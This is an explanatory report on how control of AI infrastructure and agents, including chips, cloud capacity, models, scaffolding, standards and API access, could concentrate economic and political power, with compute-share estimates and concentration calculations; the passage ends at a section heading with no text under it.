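# How control of AI infrastructure and AI agents could concentrate power

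## What AI agents run on, and what it means to control it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, websites or other software, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket instead of just answering questions about flights, as a chatbot would. To do this, it needs computer chips, a building that powers and cools them, a trained model, software that turns the model's output into actions, and access to the websites it uses. The hardware and software that agents run on and use to reach other systems make up AI infrastructure. Many companies own parts of this infrastructure, and governments have power over some of it. The person using the agent rarely owns more than the phone or laptop they use it on.

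Agents of this kind are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and 24 of them were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

### One trip, layer by layer

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for under £400. An app on her phone sends the request to a data centre, where specialised chips run a trained model to produce output, a process called inference. Each step uses computing capacity, or compute, and Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Inequality* that the cost can grow large as tasks become more complex. The company that makes the chips sets their price and chooses its customers, and a government can block a sale abroad by withholding an export licence.

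The company that builds a model may not own the data centre it runs in. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, described how OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, made deals with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud provider rents out computing capacity, and it can raise the rent, monitor how customers use its machines, or end the contract.

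Nearly all the agents in the index relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. A company that builds its agent on someone else's model usually reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The model's owner sets the terms and can raise the price, change the model or close the account. The owner has less control over users of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. But those users need compute and engineering skill, and Sharp and colleagues point out that better-resourced users have more of both.

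A model on its own only produces output. A separate program, called scaffolding or a harness, reads that output, carries out the commands in it (open this page, click that button), returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The scaffolding's maker decides which tools the agent may use, what records to keep, and when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it needs the user's approval at checkout. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, continued to the end of a task once it had started. Of the thirty products, 23 were fully closed, so outsiders could not inspect or alter their source code.

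The agent needs a shared format for its requests to the woman's calendar and a booking system. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024 and which twenty of the thirty agents supported. The people who write such a standard decide what an agent can ask for and how, even if they never see her calendar or charge her anything. When they revise the standard, anyone who has built on it must adapt.

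Before taking the booking, the airline may want to know whose agent this is. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every request, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. No other agent in the index did this, and six used settings that made their traffic look like it came from an ordinary person's browser. A body that issues identities for agents could refuse one to a newcomer, or revoke it later. The bank that handles the payment sees the purchase, may take a fee, and can decline or reverse the payment.

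The airline's and the hotel's own websites come last. Their owners can shut agents out, slow them down or forbid them in the terms of service. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that platforms often do so in secret. They also see a legal standard forming in the United States, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. If that standard holds, the woman could be entitled to book the room herself but not to have an agent do it.

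So many parties can stop this trip. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) write in *Agentic AI* that control at any layer shapes what is possible at the layers above it. But no single company in the story runs the whole route. Staufer and colleagues found that control of the agent business is fragmented. OpenAI, for instance, controls both the model and the scaffolding of its agent but has limited control over what happens when the agent interacts with outside tools.

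How much a refusal matters depends on the alternatives. If one hotel turns the agent away, the woman loses only that option. A refusal matters more when it comes from a chokepoint, a part of the infrastructure that many depend on, few control and nobody can quickly replace.

### The shared systems around agents

Some of these layers exist only because agents have to deal with strangers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls them agent infrastructure, defined as technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. The definition leaves out whatever an agent needs merely to operate, such as cloud compute and memory, so it is much narrower than AI infrastructure as a whole. The paper compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights and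 roundabouts, which shape how drivers interact, whereas driver training works on the drivers themselves.

Chan and colleagues identify three functions of agent infrastructure. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or someone else. It includes linking an agent to a legal person, certifying claims about how it behaves, and giving it an ID. Interaction means shaping how agents deal with others, through separate channels for agent traffic, layers that let a person review or reject an action, protocols for agents to talk to each other, and mechanisms that make their commitments binding. Response means detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

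On the Lisbon trip, attribution would let the hotel find out who is responsible for the booking, and a rollback would cancel it if the agent had picked the wrong month. Most people would want both. But the ID system used for attribution also gives its operator a list of who may take part. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could gain by making its system incompatible with its competitors' systems.

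### Owning, using and controlling

Owning data centres and controlling AI are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Ownership is a legal title, and it can come with very little say. A pension saver with a few Microsoft shares owns a tiny part of many data centres but decides nothing about any of them. A company can also use a layer without owning it. An AI developer, for example, may run machines rented from a cloud provider day and night.

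Control here means the ability to decide who may use a layer, on what terms and for what ends. It often goes with ownership, but a government can control the movement of chips it has never owned by granting or withholding export licences. Those who write a connection standard control something that is hardly property. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) calls this kind of control structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. The paper locates structural power in finance, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and regulation, as well as in the ownership of models and data.

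Control also comes in degrees, and the user has some. The woman in Leeds can cancel her subscription. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no model supplier can switch it off, though the airline can still block her agent.

### Power, and when it becomes concentrated

The sociologist Max Weber, in a passage that the website Who Rules America quotes, defined power as the chance of people to realise their will even against the resistance of others. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned a similar intuition into something measurable. One actor has power over another so far as the first can bring about conduct that would not have happened anyway. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing when A intervenes, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A stays out. The amount of A's power over B in that matter is then

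M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a particular book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

Dahl also separated the base of power, the resources someone could exploit, from the means of exploiting them. The base is "inert, passive" until someone uses it. Data centres, models and widely used standards are bases in this sense, and how much power they yield depends on what the other side could do instead. In an invented example, a model supplier wants a small company to remove a feature from its agent. The company would do so with probability 0.2 if left alone and 0.9 if the supplier threatened to cut off access, so M is 0.7. If a rival began offering an equally good model at the same price, the same threat might raise the probability only to 0.3, and M would fall to 0.1 even though the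 supplier's resources had not changed.

Dahl admitted that the measure covers only one kind of response at a time, and that there is no valid way to combine the size of someone's influence, the number of people affected, and the number of kinds of conduct involved. So no single number, such as a company's share of the world's chips, can measure how much power it has.

Dahl's formula also fits orders and threats more naturally than subtler influence. Lazar defines power more broadly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. An agent that never shows the woman a certain hotel gives her no order, but it removes one of her options, changes her idea of what Lisbon costs, and leaves the hotel's owner worse off.

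Concentration of power, then, is a rise in the share of decisions affecting many people that a few can make without others being able to refuse, correct or replace them. The lack of a check matters as much as the share of decisions. A central bank makes decisions for millions, but a legislature can rewrite its mandate. Some definitions also include the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the risk as a concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. Both are reasonable concerns, but one can occur without the other, because a few people could hold unchecked power and still share the benefits generously.

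*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case, in which a tiny number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns even 1% of the world's GDP and that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies.

### From market share to political power

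People tend to use "concentration" to mean three different things. Market concentration means that a few sellers make most of the sales. Economic power is the ability to set terms that others have to accept because they lack a decent alternative. Political power is control over decisions that bind everyone in a territory, customers or not, and over the courts, police and armies that enforce them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly distinguishes economic power, which works through capital markets, banks and supply chains, from authority, which works through democratic institutions, corporate governance and law. It treats physical force as a separate kind of power that includes control over critical infrastructure, along with the military and the police.

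A market can be concentrated without giving its suppliers economic power. Almost all the agents in the index ran on three model families, but nine of the thirty products explicitly let customers choose among providers, so a supplier that doubled its price could quickly lose that business. Economic power also doesn't determine who governs. A company that can dictate terms to every airline in Europe can still have to obey a tax law it spent heavily trying to defeat.

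Economic power can become political power, however, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on two accounts of how. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with a strong hold on its market has both the money and the incentive to spend on politics, and that the influence it gains helps to protect that hold. The first route can fail if the dependent country finds another supplier, and the second if the legislature votes against the firm's interests.

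### What agents change

People worried about the power of large technology companies long before there were useful agents. Search engines and social media feeds affect what people see and buy, and a ban from a marketplace can ruin a business. Agents add to this power because they act as well as inform, so whoever sets an agent's defaults is closer to the final decision than any search engine was. A search engine that favours one hotel chain still leaves the user to look at the results and book. An agent may search, choose and pay, and its user may see only the confirmation.

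Agents are also easy to copy. Sharp and colleagues compare running many of them in parallel to directing a workforce, whereas earlier technology gave people better tools. Someone with enough compute to run ten thousand agents can try many approaches to a problem at once, or flood a public consultation with comments. Sharp and colleagues also cite research showing that the returns from adding agents fall sharply when the agents are too alike. Even so, having more compute is an advantage separate from the quality of the model.

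The powerful have always needed other people's cooperation, and the most serious change is that AI agents could reduce that need. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Large workforces have to be paid and at least roughly persuaded, and some of their members refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If agents can do the work, that check on power weakens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters to seize power. That would require AI more broadly capable than people, and institutions willing to give it those jobs.

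All of these properties can also help spread power. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help ordinary users compare prices, challenge unfair charges and leave services that treat them badly, because an agent can work across many companies' systems without those companies' cooperation. An agent that negotiates for a tenant is as easy to copy as one that negotiates for a landlord. Which of them can carry out its task depends largely on who controls the layers between the agent and that task.

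### Two claims

The claim that control of these layers could concentrate power is a causal one that depends on four conditions. Few enough actors must control a layer, others must lack a substitute, the controllers must be able to turn that position into wealth or leverage, and courts, voters and competitors must fail to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not automatically support the entire pathway, and the same is true here. Figures on who owns the chips, however lopsided, bear mainly on the first condition.

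The other claim is that choices about this infrastructure are not neutral. This idea has a long history in the study of technology, notably in the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner. Gamba and colleagues call a technical decision political when several designs would have worked and the party choosing among them had an interest in the outcome. Examples include deciding whether a website must admit an agent that proves whom it represents, and deciding who gets a vote on the next version of a protocol. Political decisions can still be good engineering. A company can restrict agents for sound security reasons and also benefit from the restriction, which is partly why such choices are hard to challenge.

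## Who owns the computing capacity, and how many agents it can run

Most agents run on chips in data centres, so the number of chips limits how many agents can work at once. Five American companies own most of these chips: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

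According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held the largest share of the world's AI computing capacity, about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and average prices, and then how many went to each buyer. Nvidia, the largest designer, has told investors that the biggest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to help divide that half among them.

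Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by the theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations it can do per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that the unit works best for comparing chips used in training. It ignores memory, which matters more for inference, which agents depend on.

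The estimate also defines ownership loosely. If a cloud company provides chips to an AI developer, the estimate counts the chips as the cloud company's, even if outside investors paid for part of the building. It counts chips from the time of sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. An earlier version put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both versions show the share rising, so the trend is more certain than the exact figure.

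### The companies that use the chips

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are not the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five frontier developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
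|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips, using the mix of models Nvidia was selling and the power each one draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending came to 1.64 million, close to the power-based estimate.

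The figure for Anthropic, about 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a competitor, OpenAI, in a memo to its own investors. That would be roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference. For Google and Meta, it is hard to decide which chips to count, because both companies also use AI to choose advertisements and rank posts.

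The estimate for OpenAI also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. But OpenAI probably can't switch those chips to its own research or products, so counting them would exaggerate what it controls.

These are Epoch AI's latest company-by-company estimates, but the industry has grown a lot since they were made. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the order in the table may already have changed.

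### Why the biggest users rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, mainly because of the cost. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise themselves. Hyperscalers can pay for construction from their large older businesses, and they have other customers for a data centre if one developer's demand falls short.

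Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that this spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

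A developer that rents computing capacity depends on the owner, but the owner can also come to depend on the developer. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later. Anthropic is also by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic has more than half of the total capacity of the chip's second generation. Amazon could hurt Anthropic badly by switching those machines off, but it would then have many chips and no obvious customer for them.

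### From chips to agents

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often part of a word. If C is the number of chips doing inference, r the tokens each chip produces per second, and a the tokens per second each agent needs, the number of agents that can run at once is

N = C × r ÷ a

The hard part is estimating r. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated it for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Emberson and Sevilla assumed that every chip was running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China.

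They calculated how long a rack of 72 chips would take to do the arithmetic and how long it would take to move data in and out of memory. The two can happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. They then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs, which lowered the estimate for one type of rack from more than 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

The number of agents that chips can run depends heavily on context length, the amount of text the model must process for each request. The model processes the whole context before writing, stores a record of it, and uses that record to generate every new token, so longer contexts require more arithmetic and memory. The world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second (about 5,900 per chip) if each request had 8,000 tokens of context, but only 6 billion (about 1,800 per chip) at 25,000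 tokens and 500 million (about 150 per chip) at 128,000.

OpenAI, for example, used roughly half its compute, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for inference in 2025. One Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so OpenAI's inference fleet was equivalent to about 344,000 Blackwell chips, a tenth of the world's supply. Suppose all of them ran agents using a model like Kimi K2.6, and each agent needed 35 tokens per second, which Emberson and Sevilla treat as about the slowest speed users will accept.

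| Context per request | OpenAI's output per second | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.0 billion tokens | 58 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 610 million tokens | 17 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 51 million tokens | 1.4 million |

The middle row is closest to ordinary work by coding agents, whose requests average around 25,000 tokens. The estimate of 17 million agents would fall to 12 million if OpenAI's chip count were at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and rise to 22 million at the high end. Context length makes a much bigger difference. A company that found a way to keep its agents' contexts short could run more of them than a competitor with twice as many chips.

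The table's figures also depend on the size of the model and the share of capacity available for agents. OpenAI's leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and a model that needed three times as much computation per token would cut every figure to a third. OpenAI also serves around a billion users. If ordinary chat took 80% of its inference capacity, the figure in the middle row would fall to about 3.5 million agents.

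However, Emberson and Sevilla's method may understate how many agents a chip can serve, because it treats each request as new. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, points out that an agent's successive requests repeat most of the same text. A system that keeps the stored record can avoid processing that text again. Agents also spend time waiting for websites and other programs, and another agent can use the chip during that time.

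Memory limits how far this sharing can go, because each waiting agent's record has to be stored. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that this limit is extremely important for agents and that the usual models of chip performance miss it. By Emberson and Sevilla's figures, the record for a 128,000-token context takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so one of their racks can hold about 2,900 such records alongside the model, but it can generate text for only about 300 such agents at a time. If the agents spent much more than 90% of their time waiting, the rack would run out of memory before it ran out of computing power, unless the operator moved some records to slower storage.

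Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried to convert computing capacity into a number of human workers. It estimated that OpenAI, which then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could deploy the equivalent of 7 million human workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. One of its methods compared the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 used on software tasks with the time people took to do them. By that measure, the model used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work. An agent writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day, so it might do anything from less than half of one person's daily work to nearly four people's. This comparison applies only to tasks the model could do.

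There may not be enough capacity for everyone who wants it. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as much as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The world could supply the larger amount at medium context lengths but not at the longest ones. Demand also seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, and supply only 3.4-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is faster than the earlier figure for supply but still well below the tenfold growth in demand.

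When chips are scarce, whoever owns them has to decide who gets served, by raising prices, setting quotas or giving priority to some uses. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy times. Emberson and Sevilla expect everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly, while the largest ones go to people who can pay.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It runs from nearly zero, when there are many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The five frontier developers were using about 6.13 million H100-equivalents between them, so among those five the index is

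28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

Most of the score of 2,220 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index comes from counting only five companies, because five companies of exactly equal size would score 2,000. That is already above 1,800, the level above which the US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

Suppose instead that the market is all the AI compute in the world and that the five companies use half of it. Each company's share halves, and the square of that share falls to a quarter of what it was, so together they add about 555 to the index. The other half could add almost nothing if thousands of small users shared it, or 2,500 if one company used it all. The worldwide index could therefore be anywhere from about 555 to about 3,055.

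Half is also only a round number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that perhaps only 16 million, or even 12 million, were running. The five developers' contribution would be about 210 with a total of 20 million, 325 with 16 million, or 580 with 12 million.

The index can also be calculated for the owners of the chips. Google owns a quarter of the world's chips, which contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers own about 46% between them, which adds at least 530, the minimum being an equal split. The worldwide index for ownership is therefore at least 1,150 before counting any other owners, about twice what the five developers contribute in the half-the-world case.

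The right market boundary depends on what a customer could switch to. A company that wants an agent to sort invoices could use many models on almost any modern chip it can rent, so the wide market is the right one. A company that needs the newest model to work on a large codebase may have only a few model developers to choose from. A chip that Meta uses to rank Instagram posts belongs in the market for agents only if Meta would use it for agents when prices rose. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had no cloud business to rent it out.

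### The compute outside the frontier developers

Most AI compute lies outside the five developers, and its owners compete with each other. Both facts can be used to argue that the worry about concentration is overblown. Much of this compute runs recommendation systems, models from smaller developers, or AI for images, biology and robotics. Some of it runs open-weight models, which since January 2026 have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

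A useful number of agents can also run on a fairly small fleet. Ten thousand agents running at once, each with 25,000 tokens of context, would need about 200 Blackwell chips, or three racks. A university or mid-sized company could rent that many chips and run the agents itself, as long as an open-weight model was good enough for the work.

Competition between owners has also made the largest renters less vulnerable to any one supplier, because they can turn to others. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft but now also buys capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX, which develops competing models. Colossus 1 provided about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

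But the alternatives are expensive, and the same few companies own most of them. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute and the Chinese companies own 5%. SpaceX and CoreWeave own some of the remaining quarter. Chips that are already running advertisements or serving another customer under a long contract aren't available to a newcomer. By May 2026, hourly prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, a sign that there was little spare capacity.

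The objection is a good reason to doubt that a few companies can stop everyone else from running agents, but a weaker reason to doubt that only a few can run millions of them. Anyone else who tried would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips from a small group of owners. That advantage could grow if the leading developers take a larger share of the world's compute.

### Chip designs, factories, memory and power

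The owners compete with one another but buy from many of the same suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Nvidia's share alone would add at least 3,600 to a Herfindahl index for chip design, so chip design is far more concentrated than data-centre ownership.

Google's TPUs are the main challenge to Nvidia's position. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. That was twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before, and more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Google once kept TPUs almost entirely for its own use, but Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of them in 2026. A second large seller would give buyers some bargaining power against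 Nvidia, though Google would gain influence over developers whose models compete with its own.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their advanced chips. A customer that switches from Nvidia to Google's TPUs avoids Nvidia's prices but is still exposed to a disruption at TSMC. The high-bandwidth memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. New factories for chips or memory take years to build, so a buyer who loses a supplier can't quickly replace it. Advanced chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory both fit the definition of a chokepoint better than most data centres do.

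A shortage of electricity can slow the whole AI industry without giving any one company much control over who runs agents. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's use, and a site without a grid connection can't run its chips. But many utilities, grid operators and local authorities supply or approve that power, so a developer that can't get it in one place can try another.

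More efficient chips also ease the limit on electricity. Since mid-2024, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, while its electrical capacity has doubled about every ten. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt. Companies that can get the newest chips therefore have both faster machines and more computing from the same grid connection.

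### The United States and China

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a group it calls the G7+ across eight layers of the AI industry. It rates China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. It rates the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. It rates the two sides as level in AI models.

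The gap in chips is visible at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, which has about 1.1 million. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, half of what Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI's mostly Nvidia fleet.

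China has at least one larger site than Horinger, Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI puts at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of Colossus 2. There may be others, since Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites looks likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site in the United States is due to reach 3.7 million.

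A single huge site mainly helps with training, but agents can run at many smaller sites, so a country's total compute is a better guide to how many it could support. Epoch AI's study of customs records and Chinese production found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch's other estimate, which uses a different method and leaves out smuggled chips, is that Chinese companies own 5%. Neither figure includes any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

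Memory is the main obstacle to China making up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine.

Imports could narrow the gap much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

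## How providers and governments can cut off, limit or watch agents

Most companies that use AI agents rent the model, the machines it runs on, or both. If a supplier withdraws either, the agents stop. Governments can force a supplier to do this by forbidding a sale, imposing sanctions on a customer or ordering a model off the market.

### Why outsiders can stop a hosted agent

A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers. Each request a business sends to the model includes a key, a string of characters that identifies the account, and the provider checks the key before running the model. The provider can stop all of a customer's agents just by cancelling the key, because their next requests will return an error. An agent cut off while booking a trip may have booked the flight but not the hotel.

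The provider can also slow agents down by capping the number of tokens an account may use each minute. It can replace the model with a new version, or change the filters and hidden instructions around it. Even a small change can disrupt an agent, because its scaffolding is built to handle the model's commands in a particular format. The provider can also read what the agent reads, since a model can't normally work on encrypted text.

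| What the provider does | How | What the customer needs in order to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | Cancels the key or account | Another supplier with spare capacity, and an agent already tested on that supplier's model |
| Slows it | Caps requests or tokens per minute | Enough capacity elsewhere for the excess |
| Raises the price | Changes the tariff | A comparable model that costs less |
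| Alters it | Changes the model, filters or hidden instructions | Tests that catch the change, and a right to keep the old version |
| Watches it | Stores and scans inputs and outputs | A model on machines the provider can't reach |

The customer also needs its own copy of whatever the agent has stored, such as notes on past tasks. This is easier with a local agent, whose software runs on the user's machine. But if the agent calls a provider's model, the provider can still cut off access to that model.

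The harm a cutoff does to a company depends heavily on how much spare capacity other suppliers have. Suppose a provider cuts off a company whose agents all use one model, and other suppliers can take on 20% of the work immediately and another 10 percentage points each week. The company loses 80% of its agents' work in the first week, 70% in the second and so on, or 3.6 weeks' worth in total. If other suppliers had already agreed to take half the work on demand, and then added capacity at the same rate, it would lose only 1.5 weeks' worth.

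A customer with enough bargaining power can prevent the provider from monitoring or controlling a model from the start. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. Once Claude Gov is running on a military system, Anthropic can't view the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

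*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A company that owns all the data its agents use and has a sound contract could sue a provider that cut it off, but its agents would still be idle while the case went through court.

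### The power to exclude and the power to observe

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how states turn networks that others depend on into weapons. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

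Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. The United States could also watch much of the internet's traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to shut others out, so a state can watch a network without being able to cut others off from it.

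Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as any actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition covers a company selling access to a model. An AI provider can usually both watch the agents it hosts and cut them off.

A provider that cuts off a customer loses revenue, and other customers notice and may look for a second supplier. But a provider can watch a customer's agents for years without anyone noticing. Switching to another supplier restores an agent's service but doesn't erase the logs the first provider already has. If that provider also competes with the customer, it could use the logs to see which features are worth copying.

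A government can also use a provider's access to observe agents. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order an American cloud company to hand over a customer's data even if the company stores it abroad. If a European business runs its agents on an American provider's servers in Frankfurt, both American and German courts could therefore order the provider to hand over the agents' data.

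### Windsurf, an Israeli military unit and the International Criminal Court

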